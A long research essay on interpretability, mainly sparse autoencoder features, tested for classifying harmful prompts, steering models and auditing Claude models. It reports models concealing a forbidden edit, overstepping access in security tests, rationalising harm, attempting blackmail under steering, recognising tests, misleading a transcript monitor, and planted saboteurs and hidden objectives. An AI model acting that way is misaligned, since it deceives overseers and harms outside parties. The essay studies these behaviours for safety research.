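Anthropic's early results were mildly encouraging. In October 2024, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, compared classifiers trained on features with classifiers trained on raw activations, using Claude 3 Sonnet and an 18-layer research model. The task was to tell harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones. The two kinds of classifier did about equally well on most tests, but features did clearly better when the researchers translated the prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded them in base64. On that test the feature classifier scored 0.96, which means that it would rank a harmful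 and a harmless prompt in the wrong order 4 per cent of the time. The raw-activation classifier scored 0.90, an error rate of 10 per cent.

The good results depended on several choices. The team trained the SAE on extra biology text and used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt rather than its value at the last token. The SAE and the classifier also needed the tags that mark human and assistant turns if the language model had seen those tags in training. On a test set called "human", raw activations from Claude 3 Sonnet did slightly better than features. The team describes the work as preliminary and says raw activations may be preferable when accuracy matters most.

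Smith and colleagues chose a broader concept, whether the user wants something harmful. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Some contained jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Others quoted a harmful request for an innocent purpose, such as asking how many words it contained. For the unfamiliar test, the team took 3,850 prompts from other datasets and added jailbreaks and innocent purposes that were not in the training prompts, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals.

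A linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single feature couldn't separate the training examples. Probes using about 20 features could, and they also worked on new prompts of the same kind. They did distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected them to do better than the linear probe. Training the sparse autoencoders further on chat data closed about half the gap with the linear probe.

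The features missed some of the relevant information. When the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the score on familiar prompts hardly changed, but the score on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.048. The part of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild therefore helps a probe recognise harmful intent in new settings. Bricken and colleagues had also found that classifiers worked about as well on this remainder alone as on features or raw activations, perhaps because shrinkage leaves traces of every feature in it.

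The linear probe scored 0.999, which left almost no room for the SAE probes to beat it, so this task could only show whether they would match it. They scored lower, but they might do better on other tasks.

### A hundred more classification problems

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. The questions ranged from simple ones, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. The researchers again used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on a Llama model. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. The baselines were a linear probe and four other standard classifiers.

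The study tested whether adding SAE probes to the five standard methods improved performance. For each dataset, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation examples, then measured its performance on separate test examples. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding a method can lower performance because the probe that does best on the validation examples may have done so by luck.

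The team had expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, so they reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer up to 19 times as common as the other, and flipped up to half the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these cases. They also tended to do worse than a linear probe on eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples. For one of these, the task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. A single feature scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, because it didn't fire on the French phrase. In Anthropic's test, translation was one of the changes that features handled better than raw activations did, so features evidently vary in how well they carry over to other languages.

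Kantamneni and colleagues also suspected that Anthropic's comparison had used a weak baseline. Bricken and colleagues had taken the highest value across the prompt for each raw coordinate as well as for each feature. This suits features better than single coordinates of the residual stream, which have no particular meaning. A better baseline learns which tokens to pay attention to:

score = α₁(x₁·v) + α₂(x₂·v) + …, where the weights α are the softmax of x₁·q, x₂·q, …

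Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the activations at each token. The learned direction v detects the concept, and the learned direction q determines how much each token counts.

SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of datasets. Using each feature's highest value across tokens raised this to 19.6 per cent, on a sample of 60 datasets, but the figure fell to 8.7 per cent when the researchers added a better baseline. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a recurring pattern in the project, in which SAEs looked promising until the team tried hard to find a strong baseline. The researchers didn't have Anthropic's data, so they couldn't check whether a better baseline would also weaken its result on translated and encoded prompts.

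In an exchange about DeepMind's results, Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, questioned whether such experiments test SAEs. He argued that the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which might be false even with a perfect dictionary. DeepMind's Neel Nanda replied that he would have accepted slightly worse performance, but that a large gap suggests the SAEs failed to find the right concept. Either "harmful intent" isn't one of the model's own concepts or the SAEs didn't learn it, and he counts both against SAEs as a practical tool.

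Another commenter suggested separating these possibilities by predicting something the model itself does, such as whether it will refuse a request. The labels reflect a human idea of harm, and the model's idea may be slightly different, so a dictionary that captured the model's idea perfectly could still perform worse than a probe trained on the human one. Predicting the model's behavior would be a fairer test of a method for explaining models, but a company that wants to block harmful requests still needs to detect what humans consider harmful.

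### Steering towards a chosen concept

Features might still be better for changing a model's behaviour than for classifying text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for both purposes on two Gemma 2 models. For each layer tested, it sampled 500 concepts from the automatic labels of SAE features, so every concept supposedly had its own feature. Methods that need labelled data received 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

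One of the simplest methods is difference in means. Researchers average the activations for examples that contain the concept, and subtract the average for examples that don't:

w = mean(x with the concept) − mean(x without it)

Researchers compute w·x to detect the concept in a new activation x, and they steer the model by adding a multiple of w to its activations.

For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while the researchers tried to make it bring in the concept. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read as fluent text (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

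score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single 0 brings the score to 0. A model that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence and ignores the question therefore scores 0.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
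| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Bad labels caused much of the SAEs' deficit in detection. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas. When they instead used the labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on the same task, so access to the model's activations gave even the well-chosen features almost no advantage.

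Choosing better features for detection did not help with steering. The linear probe's results differed even more between the two tasks, as it was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering. A direction can indicate that a concept is present even if the model doesn't use that direction to write about the concept. Prompting did best by a wide margin, though the comparison is a little unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions.

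In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argued in *Steering LLMs?* that better labels would make SAEs much better at steering. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag each post with its topics. For each feature, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which the feature fired, and looked for the tag that best matched this pattern. After discarding rare tags and features with little direct effect on the output, they kept the 50 best matches. With these features, they steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as the LoRA baseline in AxBench on several of the sites, but prompting still did better.

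This narrows the gap, but by less than the comparison with LoRA suggests. LoRA was scored on AxBench's original concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen tested topics they had chosen because a feature matched them well. Prompting also improved on the new topics, probably because the labels were simpler, and LoRA might have improved too. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept can't choose from the 50 best matches, and the dictionary may have no good feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to a model, which makes it less useful in a product than in research.

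A related problem is that features with nearly identical descriptions can have different effects. In May 2026, Anthropic published preliminary results on how to tell such features apart. When a model answers "What is the color of grass?", two of its features for green are active. Both fire on similar text and directly promote words for green. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other does nothing.

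The two features differ in which features they influence later in the model. The one that changes the answer connects to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The other connects to features for writing colours as numeric codes. This suggested that the second feature should matter when a prompt asks for a colour's code. The researchers confirmed this by asking for green's code and suppressing that feature, which made the model give the code for blue.

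To see whether this works more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to be that one. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5. Given only examples of text that activates each feature, Claude scored 0.457, hardly better than chance. Adding the words each feature directly promotes lowered the score to 0.446. Examples combined with downstream connections gave 0.381, and all three together gave 0.355.

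The usual descriptions of features are little help in predicting which of several similar features will work for steering, and their connections to other features help somewhat. The experiment covered only ten groups and didn't compare the chosen features with prompting or difference in means. In practice, connections may be useful for choosing which features to watch. In a safety test of Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, strengthening one of several features related to desperation led the model to attempt blackmail. That feature connected to others about acting on desperation, while the other desperation features connected to features about discussing it.

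### Random networks and random features

These comparisons test SAEs against simpler methods. Other evaluations report only a high score, which means little if a dictionary that has learned nothing would also score highly. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers whose weights were still random. Automatic ratings of how interpretable the features were did not distinguish these networks from trained ones.

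Even a random network receives a different vector for each word, so an SAE can find features that fire on a single word, and such features are easy to explain. Anthropic's 2023 test on a model with shuffled weights also found many of these single-word features. Ratings of how easily a feature can be explained therefore don't measure whether it reflects anything the network learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and made part of the SAE random. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, and the SAE could learn only when to activate each one. In another, they fixed the encoder directions, so chance largely determined what each feature responded to. The mildest version let the decoder directions move but kept their cosine similarity with their starting values at 0.8 or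 above.

These partly random SAEs performed nearly as well as fully trained ones on Gemma 2 2B. They scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90. On probing they scored 0.69 compared with 0.72, and on a test of editing facts 0.73 compared with 0.72. The gap was larger for reconstruction, where they explained 79 per cent of the variance compared with 85 per cent.

Even under the constraint in the mildest version, a feature can learn a great deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a concept perpendicular to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream. The versions with completely fixed parts are a stricter control, and Korznikov and colleagues report that these remained competitive too.

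Random features have a good chance of doing well in probing in particular, because a researcher who uses labelled examples to choose among 73,728 features will probably find a few that happen to track any common concept.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. The data combined 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance, a similar share to Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the true features, though a real model's features may be easier to recover than these randomly chosen directions.

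These results mean that the standard scores can't show whether a whole dictionary is sound, and that a rise of a few hundredths on such a score is weak evidence of progress. They don't prove that Claude's features are meaningless. The Golden Gate Bridge feature changed Claude's behaviour in a very specific way, and the swap from Texas to California had the effect expected from the graph.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

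The main objection to these results is that they test SAEs on the wrong use. Someone who already knows which concept to detect can collect examples and train a probe. An SAE doesn't need the concept to be chosen in advance, so it should be most useful when people don't know what to look for. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes this pattern in his team's work. He calls SAEs "actually pretty great" for suggesting unexpected explanations, but says they did worse than simple tools when the team already knew the concept.

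Anthropic's classifier note contains some of the best evidence for this. The researchers looked at which features their bioweapons classifier relied on and found one that counted strongly towards "harmless". It fired on academic formatting instructions, such as word limits and italics, which were common in the harmless training examples. They then wrote three endings with instructions of this kind and added each to 300 harmful prompts. The feature classifier labelled almost all of the 900 resulting prompts harmless, and so did the classifier trained on raw activations, so studying the features had revealed a weakness in a classifier that didn't use them.

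DeepMind's team similarly found that a feature for question marks was one of the best at separating their harmless prompts from their harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental patterns before running the main comparison. This also improved the data for the linear probe, so SAEs contributed to its near-perfect score.

Researchers can make some of the same discoveries with simpler tools, though. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that fired on ungrammatical sentences and conflicted with many of the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label on a quarter of them. In another dataset, a feature for punctuation separated human from AI-written text, because the AI's texts more often ended in a full stop. An ordinary linear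 probe also exposed both problems. For the grammar dataset, the researchers examined the sentences where the probe's output conflicted with the labels. For the other, they ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it responded most to punctuation.

Anthropic also looked for weaknesses without using features, but found only polite phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which fooled neither classifier much. However, the team examined individual coordinates of the activation, and nobody has reported whether running the whole probe over ordinary text would have revealed the formatting problem.

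The case for discovery could also fail because an SAE's dictionary often lacks rare concepts, or because the right feature can have a misleading label. In Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments, a feature that identified Italian places almost perfectly had the automatic description "names of researchers and scientific authors". A person searching the labels for Italy would have missed it. Researchers can also usually find some story in a list of plausible features, so they still need a separate test like the one with the 900 prompts.

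Marks sees another use, which falls between acting on a known concept and discovering an unknown one. Suppose a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies has learned to rely on gender, and no available data separates gender from profession, so nobody can train a probe for gender alone. A person can still read through the features the classifier uses and remove the ones about gender, as Marks and others did in earlier work. Deleting gendered words from the text later proved to work well too. That made Marks less confident that the method would succeed on harder problems, though he still thinks few other methods could attempt them. Another commenter doubted that this situation would come up often, since researchers could put the same effort into creating the missing data.

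### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that they were making basic research on SAEs a lower priority. Nanda stressed that the harmful-intent experiment was only one reason. Other groups had reported negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and problems such as absorption and missing features kept appearing. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat other methods. They also didn't expect transcoders or crosscoders to transform the field any time soon. However, they didn't call SAEs useless, and said it was very hard to tell which flaws were fundamental and which were fixable.

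In December 2025 the team went further and set out "pragmatic interpretability", which changed how they choose problems as well as methods. Nanda recalls spending the first half of 2024 trying to improve scores for reconstruction and interpretability, and doesn't think he learned much. The team now starts with a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as stopping a model from recognising that it is in a test. They then pick a task they can measure on today's models that seems a fair stand-in for that goal. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they look for an objective task to check whether they have found anything true and useful.

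They are also free to use any method that works. Nanda's leading example is Anthropic's own audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers reduced the model's awareness of being tested by subtracting a simple difference between activations. The team also includes work that doesn't explain a model at all, such as using probes to monitor a model while it runs. Probes need little extra computation because they reuse numbers the model has already computed.

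Google DeepMind's team also changed its standard of proof. In a companion post, it describes interpretability as good at producing qualitative insights but rarely complete or precise. The team therefore focused less on proving that a model contains no deception and more on explaining particular incidents. If a model inserts a security flaw into monitoring software, for example, investigators need to know whether it did so deliberately or was confused. That requires evidence about one action rather than an inventory of everything the model represents. The team still lists SAEs as a tool for suggesting explanations, alongside methods that trace a behaviour back to the training data.

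## Finding problems in Claude with features and graphs

An auditor usually doesn't know what, if anything, is wrong with a model, so can't start by training a probe for a chosen concept. Since 2025 Anthropic has used features to audit models in staged exercises, in pre-release checks and in attempts to explain behaviour that worried it.

How much credit the features deserve depends partly on how the problem was found. If researchers planted it, they can check whether the search found the right answer, but the problem is artificial. If someone had already noticed it in the model's behaviour, features may help explain it, but they weren't how it was found. The plan that Olah and Amodei described depends most on a rarer case, in which researchers find a problem inside the model before it appears in the model's behaviour.

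### Problems that researchers planted

In an auditing game, one team plants a problem in a model and others try to find it. Sam Marks and others ran one at Anthropic in March 2025, in which the planted problem was a hidden objective. Human audits take a lot of time, however. In July, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) presented three AI agents that could do parts of the work.

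One agent, an investigator, can chat with the suspect model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. According to an unofficial summary of the work, it succeeds at the auditing game 13 per cent of the time. Another agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names, and 88 per cent of its tests measured what they were supposed to. The third holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. It found 7 of the 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models, as well as unplanted behaviours in Claude 4, such as a drift towards "spiritual bliss" in some conversations.

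The agent that found 7 out of 10 did so by talking to the model, so its score is not evidence about features. The score also can't fairly be compared with the investigator's 13 per cent, because working out a single hidden objective is a different task from provoking a range of odd behaviours. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* (2025), Anthropic conceded that the agents still needed refinement.

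*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by giving the same auditing agent different sets of tools. The agent investigated 56 models built with hidden behaviours, such as loyalty to an undisclosed party or opposition to AI regulation, which the models don't reveal when asked. Tools that read a model's internals could help, but the agent did best with tools that needed only the model's inputs and outputs.

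The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted a behaviour, as well as on its tools. It found the behaviour more easily in models that had learned it from synthetic documents than in models that had learned it from demonstrations, and further training against confession made the behaviour even harder to find. Nobody knows which of these methods, if any, resembles how a problem would arise by accident.

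In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested the audit that Anthropic runs on its models before release, in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent examined five models, three of which the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic. The auditor identified all three and cleared the other two. Someone who knew there were three saboteurs and guessed would pick the right ones one time in ten, so this is decent evidence that the procedure works on saboteurs of this kind. However, the saboteurs were overt, meaning they had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so conversation alone might have exposed them. The study tested the procedure as a whole, so it doesn't show how much reading the models' internals contributed.

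### What changed in Claude Sonnet 4.5 during training

A model may behave better when it recognises a test than it would in ordinary use. Claude rarely did anything harmful after remarking that a situation looked like a test. Researchers can discard the runs in which it makes such a remark, but they can't tell from the text when it has recognised a test silently.

This worry shaped what Anthropic believed to be the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. Anthropic described the audit in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report on safety tests it published with the model in September 2025. The team trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and checked that the SAE worked about equally well on other snapshots. They then ran an early snapshot and the finished model on the same texts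 and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.

Some of the texts were honeypots, invented scenarios that give a model a reason and an opportunity to misbehave. On one set of these, the largest rise was in a feature that fires on false statements and made-up terms and promotes words such as "fake" and "fraud". The team measured only the prompts in that set, so the feature can't have been responding to Claude's own remarks about a test. The same feature ranked first on scenarios about sabotaging research, third on financial crime and fifth on blackmail. Features for fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety had also risen. On ordinary documents from the model's original training data, features hardly changed.

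The rankings needed a lot of interpretation. On the first set of honeypots, the top ten also included features for word fragments, JavaScript code and the colons after field names in a data format. The feature that rose most on the financial-crime scenarios was for sexual role-play. The researchers chose four features that seemed relevant to recognising a test and wrote some of the labels by hand. An auditor looking for a different problem might have chosen others from the same lists.

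The features didn't reveal this problem on their own, because Claude had also begun to mention tests more often as training went on. Anthropic gives both trends as its reasons for looking further. A method that needs only the models' output scores also pointed in this direction. It exaggerates the difference between two models by sampling tokens from altered scores:

amplified score = new + α(new − old)

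If Sonnet 4.5 gives a token a score of 3 and the older Sonnet 4 gives it 2, the amplified score with α = 1 is 4. The amplified model's answers described scenarios as tests more often than Sonnet 4.5's did, and often did so earlier.

Scores and transcripts can't show what Claude would have done if it had believed a scenario was real. To investigate this, the researchers collected 14 directions that might represent recognising a test, and steered the model away from each in turn. Ten were SAE features, including the original four and others with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences between activations, such as the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the one at the end of "The following is a real scenario".

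Without steering, Claude mentioned a test in over 80 of 100 honeypots and misbehaved in none. Steering away from any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less. Steering away from some of them also made Claude misbehave, in up to 8 or 9 per cent of scenarios, though for most directions the rate was between 1 and 5 per cent or zero. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of scenarios without steering. As a control, the team suppressed ten random features at the same strength, and Claude never misbehaved.

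That control makes it unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have had the same effect. The smaller increases are weak evidence, since a model that misbehaves 3 per cent of the time would still show no misbehaviour in 100 scenarios about one time in 20. The larger increases have other possible explanations. A direction could combine recognising a test with behaving ethically, although the sentences used for the simple directions don't mention ethics. Steering may also have damaged Claude's reasoning a little, since in one run it deleted incriminating files without the deliberation that usually comes first.

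The effect varied a lot with the scenario. On 50 prompts about research sabotage, misbehaviour rose from zero to one or a few cases, compared with a rate of over 40 per cent for Sonnet 4. On the financial-crime scenarios it stayed at zero. The effect was much stronger in an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes behaved worse than Sonnet 4. This suggests that later training had improved the model's conduct as well as its recognition of tests. In longer simulated conversations, where another AI played the auditor, suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature made Claude more willing to go along with harmful instructions, but Claude didn't start pursuing aims of its own.

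The team also checked whether the four features matter when nobody interferes with them. They sampled 1,000 responses from the early snapshot and excluded those that mentioned a test. In the rest, the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Recognising tests therefore seems to explain a small part of the variation in Claude's conduct on these prompts.

The features mainly helped researchers find directions they might not have thought of. However, steering also worked with simpler directions, computed by subtracting the activations for one short sentence from those for another. Anthropic used one of these in the example it describes in most detail, the deleted files. The experiment doesn't establish which type of direction is better, because the researchers scaled the features to a common length but not the simple directions.

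In the comparison between snapshots, Anthropic found no growing features for deception or secrecy. It took this as mildly reassuring but called the experiments "far from airtight". Missing or absorbed features could hide such a change. Anthropic didn't trace a circuit in the audit and left the mechanism behind the effect to future work with circuit-finding methods.

### Why Claude withheld correct answers

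In November 2025 Anthropic published preliminary work in which features explained much more of a behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly. When the researchers added a sentence in which the user stated a harmful purpose, the model got only 62 right (48.1 per cent). It didn't refuse, and it gave no sign that its answers had become unreliable.

Guessing would give about the same score. Claude might have lost track of the right answer, it might have known the answer and deliberately picked the other one on about half the questions, or something might have disrupted its choice. A person who reads only the answers can't tell which of these happened.

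The researchers started with a feature that marks correct answers, which they had found in earlier work on attention. After a harmful statement this feature was weaker overall, but it was still more active on the correct option than on the incorrect one in 93 per cent of cases. So Claude could mostly still distinguish the correct answer from the incorrect one. Next they looked at the attention heads that normally attend to the correct option and carry its letter forward. These heads often attended to the wrong option. If a later layer had been swapping the answers, they would still have attended to the correct one, so the interference came earlier.

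On ordinary questions, a feature for needing an answer pairs with the correct-answer feature and raises the attention score. When the prompt includes a harmful purpose, a second pairing lowers the score. It combines features for harmful phrases with a feature that the team labelled "refuse and redirect", because in other text that feature fires when Claude detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Suppose the correct option gains 4 from the ordinary pair and loses 3 because it looks harmful, while the wrong option gains 2 and loses nothing. The heads will then favour the wrong option, which scores 2 against the correct option's 1.

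The researchers computed the same quantity for 1,000 random pairs of features to see how unusual this second pair is. The harmful-phrase pair was 3.4 standard deviations below their average. The refusal feature had almost no direct interaction with the correct-answer feature, so the heads attend less to text because it looks harmful, not because it is true.

Suppressing the refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93 per cent, or 120 questions. Suppressing it only where a subset of attention heads in the middle layers read it worked just as well, which is good evidence that the effect runs through those heads. Weakening the harmful-phrase feature on the correct option didn't reliably help, though strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 per cent. The researchers suspect that Claude's assessment of harm is spread over many features and layers. Parts of the activation that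 the features didn't reconstruct also interacted with the refusal feature, in ways the researchers hadn't worked out.

This is one of the better arguments for features as a diagnostic tool. The features let the researchers distinguish between explanations that can't be told apart from behaviour alone, and the prediction they drew from the chosen explanation proved correct. The features came from a crosscoder, and the team combined them with the method for splitting attention scores that Anthropic had added to its attribution graphs that summer. But the researchers already knew about the behaviour and had built a dataset to bring it out. They also didn't test whether a simple difference between harmful and harmless prompts would have given an equally good steering direction.

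The base model, before post-training, didn't have this problem and kept its perfect score. Testing the finished assistant on ordinary quiz questions would have missed the problem too, since it only appears when the user states a bad intention. The team found signs of the same interaction when users describe medical symptoms and Claude sends them to a doctor, and when users ask for help with fake invoices. If that holds up, the mechanism is general and produces silent wrong answers when Claude has only two letters to choose from.

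### System cards in 2026

Anthropic continued to examine its models' internals in later system cards, including the 2026 *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, which covers a model that scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial digest of the card, describes an SAE trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the network. To find the features that mattered for a given action, the researchers used gradient attributions, which estimate how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly. This method is simpler than an attribution graph because it links features to the output without tracing how they influence one another.

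In one case, Mythos Preview gave itself permission to edit something it shouldn't have had access to, then removed the traces and called this innocent tidying. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* (2026), representations of "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active during the episode. A newer tool that puts activations into words described the clean-up as a way to avoid detection.

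The action was visible in the transcript. The internal evidence concerned its purpose, which matters because a model that tidies up after itself and a model that hides what it did can leave identical files. But a model can represent concealment without intending to conceal anything, as Anthropic's researchers warned about deception features in 2024. A concealment feature should activate on text about deleting the traces of a forbidden edit, whoever wrote it. The agreement between two different tools helps, though they aren't fully independent because both read the same activations.

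Such behaviour was harder to find before release than to explain afterwards. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from use in its own agentic tools for 24 hours while a team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. *Section 4a* of the same digest reports that these assessments missed the most worrying behaviours, which emerged only later.

Anthropic says in the summary of its June 2026 card for Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive as it takes them. Models' ability to recognise tests also remained a concern. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, and that the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models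 did, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. In both cases, the internal evidence is about behaviour that ordinary testing had already revealed.

### After the security incidents

In 2026 several Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July and a fourth later. It found all four without using activations, by scanning transcripts for signs of internet access, and found nothing as serious in a wider search of about 481 million transcripts.

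A further incident occurred at the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The institute found that agents had acted without permission against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one security challenge. Mythos 5 carried out 17 of the 19 actions the institute counted.

Anthropic's investigators wanted to know whether the models had understood what they were doing. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was simulated, and in July the company largely accepted this as the explanation. Anthropic backed away from that position in its later assessment. When the investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence in isolation, the copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly read the evidence that way after about 1 per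 cent of its actions.

The investigators got this result by asking questions, and learned more by editing the transcript and letting the model continue. Adding further hints that the environment was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't stop it. When told outright that the target was live on the public internet, it dropped its original plan every time, though in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of the task's limits stopped it in 90 per cent of runs when placed immediately before its next step, but in only 40 per cent when placed three steps earlier. So Mythos 5 seems to have continued partly because of the actions it had already taken.

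The interpretability tools here were the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which writes a paragraph explaining an activation, and the template lens, which scores how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. Neither is a feature dictionary. When Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, template lens scores for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6 per cent of positions, compared with 8.2 per cent in a matched control. Of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly called the environment simulated, 44 had an NLA explanation suggesting that it was real.

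These figures are hard to interpret because the environment *was* real, so an NLA may have been describing the web pages in front of the model rather than any doubt it had. The investigators also found signs of rationalisation in 4 per cent of Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions, with explanations such as "building a justification for continuing". As they point out, the model was writing a justification for continuing at the time, so the explanation may describe only that.

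Anthropic had a better comparison for an unreleased research model involved in another incident. In 210 answers, the model agreed that it shouldn't touch real targets and then carried on, and 10 of these answers showed a stable rationalisation signal. None of the answers in which it acknowledged that the targets were real and stopped showed this signal. Anthropic calls the internal evidence weakly suggestive and puts more trust in the models' reasoning text and their answers to questions, partly because researchers have more experience interpreting those.

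When asked whether its target was a real company, Claude Opus 4.7 said yes 89 per cent of the time, and when asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75 per cent of the time. Making the target look more real didn't change its behaviour, but a clear notice that access was prohibited stopped it completely. The investigators therefore established, without looking inside the model, that its mistake was about permission.

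One finding does favour examining a model's internals. Anthropic tested whether an automated monitor that reads transcripts would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's references to a simulation led it to judge that nothing real was at stake. It flagged about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning text. A monitor that reads activations might be harder to mislead, though removing the text was a much easier remedy.

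### Problems first found from the inside

Sorted by how each problem came to light, the cases fall almost entirely into two groups.

| Case | How the problem came to light | What carried the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing agents, 2025 | Planted | Mainly conversation; the investigator also had interpretability tools |
| AuditBench | Planted | Tools using only inputs and outputs did best |
| Overt saboteurs | Planted | A person with an auditing agent |
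| Sonnet 4.5 recognising tests | Behaviour and features together | SAE features and simple differences between activations |
| Withheld answers | Behaviour | Crosscoder features and attention analysis |
| Mythos Preview's cover-up | Behaviour | SAE features and a tool that describes activations |
| Incidents that Anthropic assessed | Behaviour | Transcripts, questions and edited reruns; newer reading tools gave weak support |

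The Sonnet 4.5 audit comes closest to finding a problem in Claude by examining its internals. The ranking of features didn't depend on anyone suspecting a problem with tests, and it would have drawn attention to one even if Claude had never mentioned tests. But Claude did mention them, so the audit doesn't show whether the team would have understood the features without that clue. The formatting weakness in Anthropic's bioweapons classifier is a clearer example, because a feature revealed it before anyone had seen the classifier fail. However, that flaw was in a small classifier trained on Claude's activations, not in Claude's own conduct.

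The gap supports only limited conclusions. Talking to a model takes little effort and testers do it early, so a problem that shows in both behaviour and features will usually be classed as behavioural. Only a problem that ordinary testing misses can belong to the third group, and there may have been few of these to find.

The security incidents are the obvious counterexample, because Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Part of the reason is that the company had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Features and activations exist only for text that the model processes, so checking them on the existing tests might have found nothing unusual. Anthropic's remedy was to add exercises of this kind to its behavioural testing. Going through a dictionary feature by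 feature, as the 2022 plan proposed, would depend less on having the right scenarios, but the Sonnet 4.5 audit ranked features by how they responded to texts the team had chosen.

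## Methods at Anthropic that read activations without a feature dictionary

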